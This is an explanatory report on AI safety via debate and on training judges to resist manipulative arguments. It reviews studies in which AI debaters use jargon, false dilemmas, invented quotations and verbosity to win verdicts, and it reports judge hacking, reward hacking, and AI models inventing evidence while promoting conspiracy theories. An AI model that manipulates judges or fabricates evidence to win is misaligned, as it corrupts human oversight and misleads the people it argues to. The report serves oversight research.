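# Training debate judges to resist manipulative arguments

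## What does a debate judge do, and why does manipulation matter?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The judge is usually a person, but can be a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers commonly train AI systems by having people rate their outputs, which stops working when people can no longer tell good work from bad. The hope is that someone who could never check a proof thousands of pages long can still follow two experts arguing over one line of it.

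The judge's verdict settles the question and also serves as the reward that trains the debaters, so they learn to do whatever wins. Over many debates, a judge who falls for tricks will produce debaters that are good at tricks. This is why it matters whether judges can learn to resist them.

### One debate, from question to reward

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aviation.

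The researchers start with a question about what US policy on supersonic aviation did in the 1970s. They write a true answer, that it restricted a market that already existed, and a false one, that it concentrated on exploratory research. They assign the true answer to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5, the *honest debater*, and the false answer to another copy, the *dishonest debater*. These names describe the side a debater is on, not its motives. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 100 words at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. The judge picks an answer and gives a confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the transcript, and does both again afterward.

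Carro and colleagues stopped there because they wanted to measure judges and did not plan to train the debaters. Training also uses the judge's votes to reward the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems by having it play two roles, one that solves the problem and one that attacks the solution. A weaker AI judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one (before any penalties for format or length), so one role can gain only if the other loses. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

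Human judges are too slow and expensive for this many debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. But a model that predicts these verdicts well will also copy the human judges' weaknesses and apply them to debates that no person reads.

In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Experimenters assign a false answer to one side to test whether a liar can win. If honest debaters always beat liars, a debater trained to win should end up honest. Many experiments also include a comparison condition called *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent.

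### Why repeatable errors do the damage

All judges make mistakes, but random ones do fairly little harm to the training signal. If a judge gets one verdict in ten wrong, purely at random, the honest debater wins 90% of the time and the dishonest debater 10%. More generally, if the random error rate is *p*, the honest debater's average reward is 1 − *p* and the dishonest debater's is *p*, a gap of 1 − 2*p*. Random errors narrow this gap and slow learning, but the honest debater still gets more reward on average as long as *p* is below one half.

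Now suppose a second judge also gets one verdict in ten wrong, but is fooled every time the dishonest debater invents a quotation and never otherwise. On a fixed set of debates, this judge has the same error rate as the first. During training, however, a dishonest debater earns 1 instead of 0 by inventing a quotation, so invented quotations become more common. If the trick fits every question, the dishonest side ends up winning every debate, so the judge's average error on the fixed set was a poor guide to its worst case.

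A small experiment in *AI safety via debate* shows a version of this. Two programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of it. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a liar took turns choosing them. The mistakes with random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. This judge was particularly easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9, and the liar's search found those weaknesses.

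The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, makes the same distinction in its theoretical work on debate. Its paper *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human judge as a function that returns an answer to each question with some probability. If the answers are noisy, a protocol can ask repeatedly and average out the noise. If the human is systematically wrong about a question, repeating it gives the same wrong answer, and only a different question will help. Debaters also influence which questions reach the human. A person who is right about nearly everything people normally ask may therefore still be wrong about most of what trained debaters ask, if those debaters have learned to steer towards questions the person gets wrong. Standard learning theory treats rare failures as random, but UK AISI notes that the worst case for safety is an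 advanced model that chooses where they occur.

In this report, an *attacker* is whoever or whatever selects or optimises arguments to obtain a wrong verdict. It can be a person, a dishonest debater, or a training process that has no intentions and keeps whatever scored well. *Judge hacking* happens when a trained AI discovers wrong outputs that the judge rewards. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school arithmetic, and AI judges accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that when AI agents do safety research, the mistakes left after optimisation are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

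### The bet that lies are easier to refute than to defend

Irving and colleagues base their case on one claim, that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They acknowledge that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

The honest debater should have an advantage because a lie has to fit everything around it. In the paper's example, two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The liar, who claims the picture shows a dog, says that the green thing is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that there should then also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and there isn't. Each new lie creates more places to check, until the dispute comes down to a single pixel that the judge can look at. The honest player usually won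 in informal games like this, though the paper left formal experiments to later work.

Under this claim, the opponent has to find the flaw in a false argument. The judge only has to recognize the flaw once the opponent points it out, and give it weight in the decision. In the paper's other example, a debate about where to go on holiday, Bali looks better than Alaska until one debater mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bali looks better again when the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without already knowing how long passports take, but has to be willing to change sides twice.

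Under the rules that Irving and colleagues have in mind, exposing one misleading point should be enough to beat an opponent who has made several. People may find this harder to apply than it sounds. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears a moving argument and a weak one from the same debater will go on believing the moving one even after the weak one is exposed as misleading. Under the original proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) relaxed this rule in its experiments with human debaters, which leaves the judge more to weigh.

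The claim can also fail in a known way that doesn't depend on the judge's character. A dishonest debater can sometimes produce an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument so tangled that the honest debater would need an impractical amount of computation to find the error. UK AISI accepts that, in theory, this can make honesty far harder than deception in some debate games. Training the judge doesn't help here, because nobody can point out the flaw. It might help when the honest debater has found the flaw and pointed it out, but the judge still votes the wrong way.

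Whether debate is useful or dangerous depends on how often manipulative arguments sway the judge. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier. If the judge is above some threshold of ability, honest debaters can correct the judge's biases and supply reasoning the judge could not have produced alone. Below the threshold, debaters learn to exploit those biases and the verdicts get worse. Irving and Askell offer the threshold as an intuition and do not claim to know which side of it people are on.

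### Three sources of wrong verdicts

A judge can reach the wrong verdict because of missing knowledge, prior beliefs or manipulation. Distinguishing these causes is useful because they have different remedies.

The most innocent cause of a judge's mistake is missing knowledge. Irving and Askell tried a few informal debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the layperson picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about what the question meant. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate they let a judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. Debate should be good at correcting this kind of error, since one of the two debaters always has a motive to supply what the judge lacks.

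Prior belief is harder to overcome. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion rather than by its logic, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Carro and colleagues designed their study so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. The share of human judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy produced no such gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after), although it did make judges more confident. So hearing an opponent helps, but more than two in five judges still chose the wrong answer after a debate in which one side had told them the truth. The debaters in that study had not been trained to win and did not know what the judges believed.

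A *manipulative argument* wins by exploiting a weakness in the judge rather than by giving good reasons. It is manipulation only if someone or something chose the argument for its effect.

In an invented example, a small company asks whether its customers' passwords are safe. It encrypts them with a strong standard cipher and keeps the key on the same server. The right answer is no, but the dishonest debater has to argue for yes. It opens by saying that banks and governments rely on this cipher, so the judge must either accept that the passwords are safe or believe that no encrypted data anywhere is safe. The honest debater replies that nobody has to break the cipher, because a thief who gets into the server gets both the passwords and the key. The dishonest debater answers that this "confuses key residency with key exposure", that the "at-rest entropy" of the store is intact, and that its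 opponent has still not named one weakness in the cipher. The judge has never heard of at-rest entropy, but votes yes because the dishonest debater sounds like an engineer.

The judge knew no cryptography, but that did not decide the verdict, because the honest debater had explained the flaw in everyday terms. The opponent's reply opened with a false dilemma. It presented two options as the only ones, and both concerned the strength of the cipher, when the fault lay in where the company kept the key. Jargon then hid the fact that the reply had not addressed the flaw. A judge could have caught both problems by asking whether the reply dealt with a thief who takes the key. The cause of the verdict would have been missing knowledge if the judge had voted yes before hearing about the key, or prior belief if the judge had always thought that "encrypted" means "safe" and refused to reconsider.

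Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, because a capable attacker will exploit whatever the judge doesn't know or already believes. The honest side can manipulate as well. In one of Kenton and colleagues' set-ups, which used a deliberately weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations, and the solver, when allowed to reply, resorted to capital letters and accusations. A debater that wins a correct verdict this way is still rewarded for manipulating the judge.

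### Teaching judges to resist

Researchers are trying to reduce errors of this kind. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of "systematic human error". One problem it covers is how to set up the rating so that a model with more expertise than its human raters still learns to produce good outputs. For example, a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million for research on AI alignment and control, lists this as an area it aims to support.

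Most of the agenda's sample questions concern how judging is set up, such as whether to give confident raters more weight, pool several raters, let them talk first or give them an AI assistant. Teaching the judges barely comes up, apart from a question about whether people can learn how much time to spend on a choice. The 2018 paper mentions it in one line, at the end of a list of possible remedies for belief bias. Irving and Askell asked more directly whether people can be trained to judge better, and suggested trying debiasing, argument mapping (diagramming how the claims in an argument support one another) and practice.

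Researchers have since tested three kinds of methods, mostly outside debate. *Inoculation* warns people about a misleading tactic and shows them a weakened, refuted example of it. *Prebunking* is inoculation against misinformation that people have not yet encountered. Lessons in evaluating arguments teach people to identify premises and conclusions and to recognise faults such as the false dilemma. Practice with feedback has people judge many cases and tells them after each one whether they were right, so it requires questions with known answers.

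## How can training lower average error and leave the worst case unchanged?

Researchers can test a course for judges by giving trained and untrained people the same debates and counting the wrong verdicts. But as debaters train, they shift towards the arguments that still work on the judge, so a judge who makes far fewer errors on the test may be as easy to fool as before. The test result and the judge's vulnerability to these debaters therefore need separate, exact definitions.

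Let *e*(*q*, *a*) be the chance that a judge gives the wrong verdict on question *q* when the dishonest debater uses argument *a*. *Average error* is the expected value of this chance over a fixed distribution *D* of questions and arguments:

average error = E[*e*(*q*, *a*)], for *q* and *a* from *D*

The 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured after debate, for example, is an average error of 42.4%.

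*Worst-case susceptibility* is the chance of a wrong verdict under the most effective argument the attacker can produce. If *A*(*q*) is the set of arguments within the attacker's reach on question *q*, then:

worst-case susceptibility = E[max of *e*(*q*, *a*) over all *a* in *A*(*q*)], for *q* from *D*

This quantity depends on the attacker as well as the judge. A more capable model, a longer search or looser debate rules make *A*(*q*) larger, which can raise the maximum but never lower it.

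The definition comes from research on image classifiers, which attackers can fool by altering a picture slightly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a few hundred random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but that sampling won't find a maximum. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly look as if it never fails.

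The measured worst case also depends on whether the maximum over tactics is taken before or after averaging over questions. Suppose half the questions in a test are medical and half are legal. An invented statistic fools the judge on every medical question and no legal one, and a false dilemma does the reverse. Each tactic succeeds on 50% of the questions, but an attacker who matches the tactic to the question wins every time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) therefore recommends finding the best attack on each item before averaging.

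The worst case can also depend on the judge. A training course might help most people and do nothing for one in ten. That failure is serious if one person's verdict can approve something dangerous, or if the attacker knows which judge it faces and can tailor its argument. It is less serious if debaters are rewarded based on thousands of verdicts from judges they can't tell apart.

In the theory of debate, "worst case" usually means the worst question. An earlier set of rules, prover-estimator debate, guarantees that debaters are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the rules it proposes, honesty is the best policy on every question that can be broken into parts in a way that is robust to small errors. The proof takes the human's answers to the smallest questions as given, so it doesn't cover cases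 where clever wording misleads the person answering them.

### One tactic in ten

Suppose ten tactics can mislead a judge. Nine of them succeed with probability 0.40, and the tenth, hiding a gap in the argument behind jargon, succeeds with probability 0.60. If a test uses all ten equally often, the judge's average error is (9 × 0.40 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.42.

Training the judge on the first nine tactics then cuts their success rate to 0.20. Average error falls to (9 × 0.20 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.24, a drop of more than two fifths. The worst case is still 0.60, because the tenth tactic works as well as before. An attacker that had relied on the other nine can switch to the tenth and succeed more often against the trained judge than it did against the untrained one.

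Another course might cover only jargon and cut that tactic's success rate from 0.60 to 0.40. Average error would barely move, from 0.42 to 0.40, and a researcher who looked only at the mean would probably drop the course. But it may be the better of the two for debate training. A dishonest debater using jargon would win most debates at a 60% success rate but lose most at 40%, so it would no longer gain by lying.

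The judge's course on nine tactics could even help a dishonest debater find the tenth, jargon. Many training algorithms reinforce a behaviour according to how far its reward exceeds the current average. If the debater uses all ten tactics equally, jargon beats the average reward by 0.18 before the course (0.60 against 0.42) and by 0.36 after it (0.60 against 0.24). The debater will therefore at first learn to prefer jargon faster than it would against an untrained judge.

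A course can only cover tactics that somebody has thought of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human ones. If their manipulative arguments are also unfamiliar, a course based on textbooks of human rhetoric could easily leave out the most effective tactic.

Average error is still useful if it is measured on the debates that trained debaters produce. UK AISI warns against measuring it only on the questions people normally ask. As the attacker in the example shifts to jargon, average error on the debates it produces rises from 0.24 towards 0.60, while average error on the original test set stays at 0.24.

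A low average error may be enough where single mistakes do little harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe after debate training. The argument needs only an upper limit on the share of wrong outputs, because the developer confines the agent to a setting where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. But the limit has to hold for the agent's outputs during use, when it is still learning from debates. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence that human judges are good enough, but they admit that nobody yet knows how low systematic error would need to be.

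### Fifty candidates

Training can also weaken every tactic equally and still leave an attacker nearly as successful, because the attacker can write many arguments and use only the best one.

Suppose 10% of an attacker's arguments would fool a judge, and training halves this to 5%. The attacker writes 50 arguments, each of which succeeds or fails independently. Before training, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.90⁵⁰, or 99%. After training, it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. An attacker who writes 103 arguments again has a 99% chance. To lower the chance for 50 arguments to 10%, training would have to cut the share that succeed to about 0.2%.

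This assumes that the attacker can tell which candidate will work. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds 10% of the time before training and 5% after, so the course halves that attacker's success rate, just as the average suggests. Most attackers will choose better than chance but not perfectly. An attacker can choose fairly well if it can practise on similar judges or on an AI model that predicts their verdicts, and the original plan for debate includes such a model. A process that trains debaters doesn't need to predict which candidate will work, because it reinforces whatever has already won.

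Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates the attacker's chance of success. Fifty rewordings of one trick will mostly succeed or fail together, so they count as far fewer than fifty independent attempts.

Repeated attempts can expose failures in a language model that a single attempt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. The one-response test missed most of the risk and a sizeable difference between the two models. The comparison with a judge is loose because the responses were drawn at random, with no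 attacker choosing among them, but a one-shot test of a judge could also miss rare failures.

### Frozen and adaptive attackers

A *frozen attacker* uses arguments fixed before the judge's training, while an *adaptive attacker* changes its arguments afterwards. In computer security, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an attack as adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works, and is limited only by the agreed rules. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must get another turn. Judges who take a refresher course would likewise need to be tested again.

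A defence that withstands one attacker may still fail against a stronger one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat the damage any particular attacker does as a lower bound on the true worst case, which may be much worse. They retested several published defences for image classifiers, including two that had seemed to keep accuracy at 75% under attack. A different search method brought one down to 0% and the other below 10%. They found no such gap for a defence that trains the classifier on attacks aimed at it as it learns, although its accuracy under attack was only 47% to begin with.

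Letting the designers of a defence write the adaptive attack doesn't fully solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports improved attacks that got past all thirteen defences it covers, even though the designers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks.

Weaknesses in human judges are slower and more expensive to find than weaknesses in image classifiers, because no one can calculate which word to change to flip a person's verdict. Trained judges may therefore resist attacks better than those thirteen defences did, but a test with a frozen attacker can't show whether they do.

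### Five checks for reading a study

A study of judge training is better evidence about the worst case if it tests judges on tactics the course did not teach, re-optimises the attacker after the training, includes honest arguments in the test, leaves a delay between training and test, and reports results by tactic and by judge as well as the mean.

A *held-out tactic* is one that appears in the test but not in the lessons. Judges who study false dilemmas and then face only false dilemmas may have learned to recognise only that fault, or merely the phrasing of the examples. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that testing a machine on the attacks used in its training will probably overestimate its defence, and that near-identical attacks add little to a test. A false dilemma on a new subject is therefore a weak test of transfer, and an invented quotation would be a better one.

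Re-optimising means that the attacker searches again, this time against judges who have taken the course. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report on protecting its AI models from malicious instructions, notes that many academic tests of such defences skip this step. The attacker should also know what the course teaches, an assumption security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. It is hardly pessimistic for debate, since debaters can tell from the verdicts which tricks have stopped working. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that the search has gone far enough by doubling it and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often.

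A test with only manipulative arguments can't distinguish a better judge from a more suspicious one. Suppose a course raises the share of misleading arguments that people reject from 60% to 80%, and the share of honest arguments they reject from 20% to 40%. With equal numbers of each, people make as many mistakes as before. In a study that left out the honest arguments, the course would appear to halve the error rate. *Can we trust the judge* proposes analysing debate verdicts with signal detection theory, which has separate measures for how well people tell good arguments from bad ones and how distrustful they are in general.

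The delay between training and testing matters because judges may work for months after a course. If the test follows within an hour, judges still remember the examples clearly and know what the researchers are looking for.

Finally, the same drop in average error can come from very different changes among judges. Average error would fall by ten percentage points if every judge improved by ten points, or if one judge in five improved by fifty and the rest didn't improve at all. Improvement can also be uneven across tactics, as the jargon example showed.

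### How many judges a study needs

If a trained judge falls for none of 300 manipulative arguments, the true failure rate could still be above zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the upper limit for studies of medical treatments in which no patient suffers harm. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *r* gives the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 1% for 300 trials.

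This limit covers only the kind of attack in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no harm detected" in a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and testing with a weak attacker is likewise not a thorough search. Even within the sample, a 1% success rate would give an attacker with 50 independent candidates a roughly 40% chance that at least one works. And if the 300 trials were split evenly among ten tactics, 30 trials without a successful attack would show only that a tactic's success rate is below about 9.5%.

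For AI models, a small sample can be used to forecast rarer failures than it contains. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query in a small sample was to produce a dangerous answer, and extrapolated from the ten highest estimates to much larger samples. Their forecast for the single worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The forecast applies to more queries of the same kind, but not to an attacker who tries something new. The method also needs a precise estimate for each query, which is cheap to get from an AI judge and very expensive to get from people. Carro and colleagues, for example, collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges but only 507 from humans.

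Human judges won't produce a clean record of 300 any time soon, so most studies will have to compare two high error rates. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives a general formula for the size of each group, which multiplies a constant by the sum of the two variances and divides by the square of the difference. The constant is about 7.85 for the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With one verdict per judge, detecting a fall in error from 60% to 50% requires 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1², or about 385 judges in each group. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,530.

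Measuring the effect of each tactic separately requires a larger sample. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge one debate each, and in most of the debates one side used one of four rhetorical tactics. Overall, the tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four separate tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant. The largest was for padding an argument with extra words, with an interval from −0.8 to 22.3. The sample is respectable by the standards of the field, but it is too small to identify the most dangerous of the four tactics.

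Testing each tactic on a small group of judges also inflates the highest measured error rate. Suppose ten tactics all mislead judges exactly 40% of the time, and a study tests each on 40 judges. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 52% on average, by chance alone. Researchers can avoid this bias by identifying the worst tactic with one group of judges and measuring its error rate again with another.

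### An experiment with four groups

An experiment that passes all five checks would need four groups, with trained and untrained judges facing either a frozen or a re-optimised attacker. No judge should be in more than one group.

Before any training, the attacker searches for arguments that mislead a set of untrained practice judges. The researchers save the best of these unchanged, including some that use tactics the course will not teach. Half the real judges then take the course, and the other half take an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Over the following weeks, the attacker runs two more searches with the same budget, one against practice judges who have taken the course and one against practice judges who haven't. The researchers then test the real judges on debates in which the honest side sometimes uses the confident tone and technical language that the course warns about.

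The untrained judges have to face a re-optimised attacker as well, because a second search makes the attacker better against everybody. Without that group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had worn off or the attacker had simply had more practice. These invented error rates show two ways the experiment might come out:

| | Frozen attacker | Re-optimised attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judges | 60% | 65% |
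| Trained judges, if the gain survives | 50% | 55% |
| Trained judges, if the gain disappears | 50% | 65% |

With the frozen attacker alone, the two outcomes look identical.

Researchers need a large sample to show that adaptation shrinks the benefit of training, because they have to compare one difference with another. If the whole ten-point gain disappears, they need about 740 judges in each group, or nearly 3,000 in all. If only half of it disappears, they need about four times as many, because halving an effect quadruples the required sample (*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*). Ideally, they would also repeat the attacker's search, since another search might have found something better.

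A team that can't run all four groups should keep the two that face the re-optimised attacker. That comparison directly tests whether trained judges are harder to fool once the attacker has had time to adapt, and about 375 judges per group would be enough to detect a fall from 65% to 55%.

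## How far do manipulative arguments move untrained judges?

Researchers can't tell what a course adds until they know how easily manipulation sways people who haven't taken one. Liu and colleagues measured this most directly, in an experiment on detective stories published in October 2026. They had AI models argue over who committed a crime, rewrote one side's speeches to include a rhetorical tactic, and counted how often people then took that side.

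### Sixty-eight debates about four mysteries

The four stories are short mysteries with known solutions. In one, someone takes a diamond necklace at a cocktail party. One AI debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses the innocent character whom readers of the story most suspected. Each debater speaks three times, first laying out the facts, then accusing, then rebutting. Neither may invent evidence. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

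Liu and colleagues tried four tactics. *Anchoring* means returning repeatedly to one early fact and measuring everything else against it. *Jargon* means restating ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms. *Fallacy* means using faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma, and *verbosity* means arguing at greater length. They used two versions of each tactic for each side of each story, which made 64 manipulated debates, and each story also had one plain debate. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it.

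The 369 participants received a fixed fee, plus a 50-cent bonus if they picked the debater who accused the actual culprit. Their only preparation was a short practice debate with the answer explained.

Applying every tactic to both sides separates the tactic's influence from the correctness of the answer. If only the false accuser had used jargon, accuracy could have fallen because jargon attracts votes or because it confuses people and makes them guess. Confusion should lower accuracy whichever side uses the jargon. If jargon attracts votes, it should lower accuracy when the false accuser uses it and raise accuracy when the true accuser does.

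The tactics attracted votes. Judges chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side used a tactic, and 50% of the time when the other side did. Half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the study's overall shift toward the manipulator. Judges therefore sided with the manipulator in 59% of the manipulated debates, compared with the 50% expected if the tactics had no influence. Yet accuracy was about 51% with or without manipulation, because the tactics helped the true accuser about as much as the false one. Measuring only overall accuracy would have missed this effect. Because the tactics also win votes for the honest side, honest debaters would learn them in debate training too.

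Manipulated debates may differ widely in their effect, which the average doesn't show. Each debate had only about five human judges, far too few to identify the most effective one, so the evidence for these differences comes from the AI judges. One jargon-filled speech about a missing school trophy led all five AI judges who had been right about the plain debate to the wrong answer, while many other speeches misled only one.

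The experiment may also overstate the danger. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the tactic, and such rebuttals are the main protection that debate offers. The verbose speeches also contained a second reason with its own facts, which a sensible judge should give some weight. Finally, judges who do no better than chance on plain debates have little basis for a verdict, so a manipulative argument may sway them more than it would sway judges who have good grounds for a decision.

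### Did it help to notice the tactic?

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased arguing, meaning style or reasoning that might sway a judge unduly. In the manipulated debates, 55% said yes, compared with 49% in the plain debates, where the researchers had added no tactic. Only 30% of the judges in manipulated debates identified the side that used the tactic, and 11% identified the tactic itself.

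The 88 judges who identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This is only tentative evidence that training judges to spot a tactic will stop them from following it, because they answered the questions after voting, and their votes may have influenced their answers. *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), a set of psychology experiments, found that people tend to see those who disagree with them as biased. A judge who has just voted against one side may well call that side biased, and if that side is the manipulated one, the answer counts as a correct identification.

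The counts support this reading. Only judges who had noticed some bias were asked which side it was on. If the 88 who identified the manipulated side all came from that group, another 76 noticed bias but did not attribute it to that side. By subtraction, about 61 of those 76 (80%) had voted for the manipulated side, compared with 53% of the 133 judges who noticed nothing. The 63% for "everyone else" therefore combines two very different groups, and judges who identified the manipulated side were not much more resistant (48% voted for it) than judges who noticed nothing (53%).

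Even if noticing a tactic does help, some people may read more carefully, which would make them both better at spotting tactics and harder to sway. Teaching other people the names of the tactics would not necessarily make them read more carefully. People who said they were familiar with the kind of bias in their debate followed it just as often as people who did not.

Judges who identified the manipulated side did not reach better verdicts. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the other judges. In this experiment the manipulated side was right in half the debates, so a judge who turned against it would reject as many true accusations as false ones. To test whether teaching judges to recognize manipulation improves their verdicts, researchers would have to teach a random half of the judges and compare their verdicts with the other half's.

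### Speaking order and physical evidence

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of the tactics, and Liu and colleagues attribute it to the order of speaking. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the first pair of stories may simply have been easier. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair, and 51% and 29% on the second.

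The AI judges did slightly worse on the first pair in the plain debates, which is weak evidence against that explanation. However, they may have had the opposite preference. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the debater who spoke second had the advantage. Running each debate in both orders would have settled the question, and Carro and colleagues did swap the order of the arguments in their debates.

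The judges' written explanations give only weak support for advising judges to focus on physical evidence. Of the judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other reasons. But nearly all of this difference comes from the necklace story, in which the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. There, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time and the others 25%. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the others (63% against 76%), and in the remaining two stories only three judges relied on it. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the tactics, since those who cited it sided with the manipulator 69% of the time, slightly more than average.

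The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to follow the manipulated side. Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable. Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing checklists from the courtroom but did not test any.

### Judges with strong beliefs

Nobody in that experiment had a stake in who took the necklace. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 68 judges with strong views on COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. They assessed factual claims, for example that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, argued for each claim and another argued against it over three rounds, and the judge could question both.

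Accuracy rose from 63.2% before debate to 70.1% after it. In consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In the consultancy sessions, which had no opposing debater, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one. Consultants arguing for the right answer were more persuasive, and judges who started out wrong accepted it 75% of the time. Adding an opponent helped mainstream judges in particular. They gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, even though every debate included someone arguing for the wrong answer and only about half of the consultancies did.

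It is less clear whether debate helps sceptics as much. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 among sceptics, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance. Judges who began both confident and wrong moved to the right answer in only a third of debates.

The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' study mostly cited conflicting evidence and rarely used stories or appeals to emotion. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people can resist a well-argued false claim than about whether they can resist rhetorical tricks.

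### When an AI promotes a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied one-sided persuasion on a much larger scale in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and in three experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

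| AI model | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when rebutting (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

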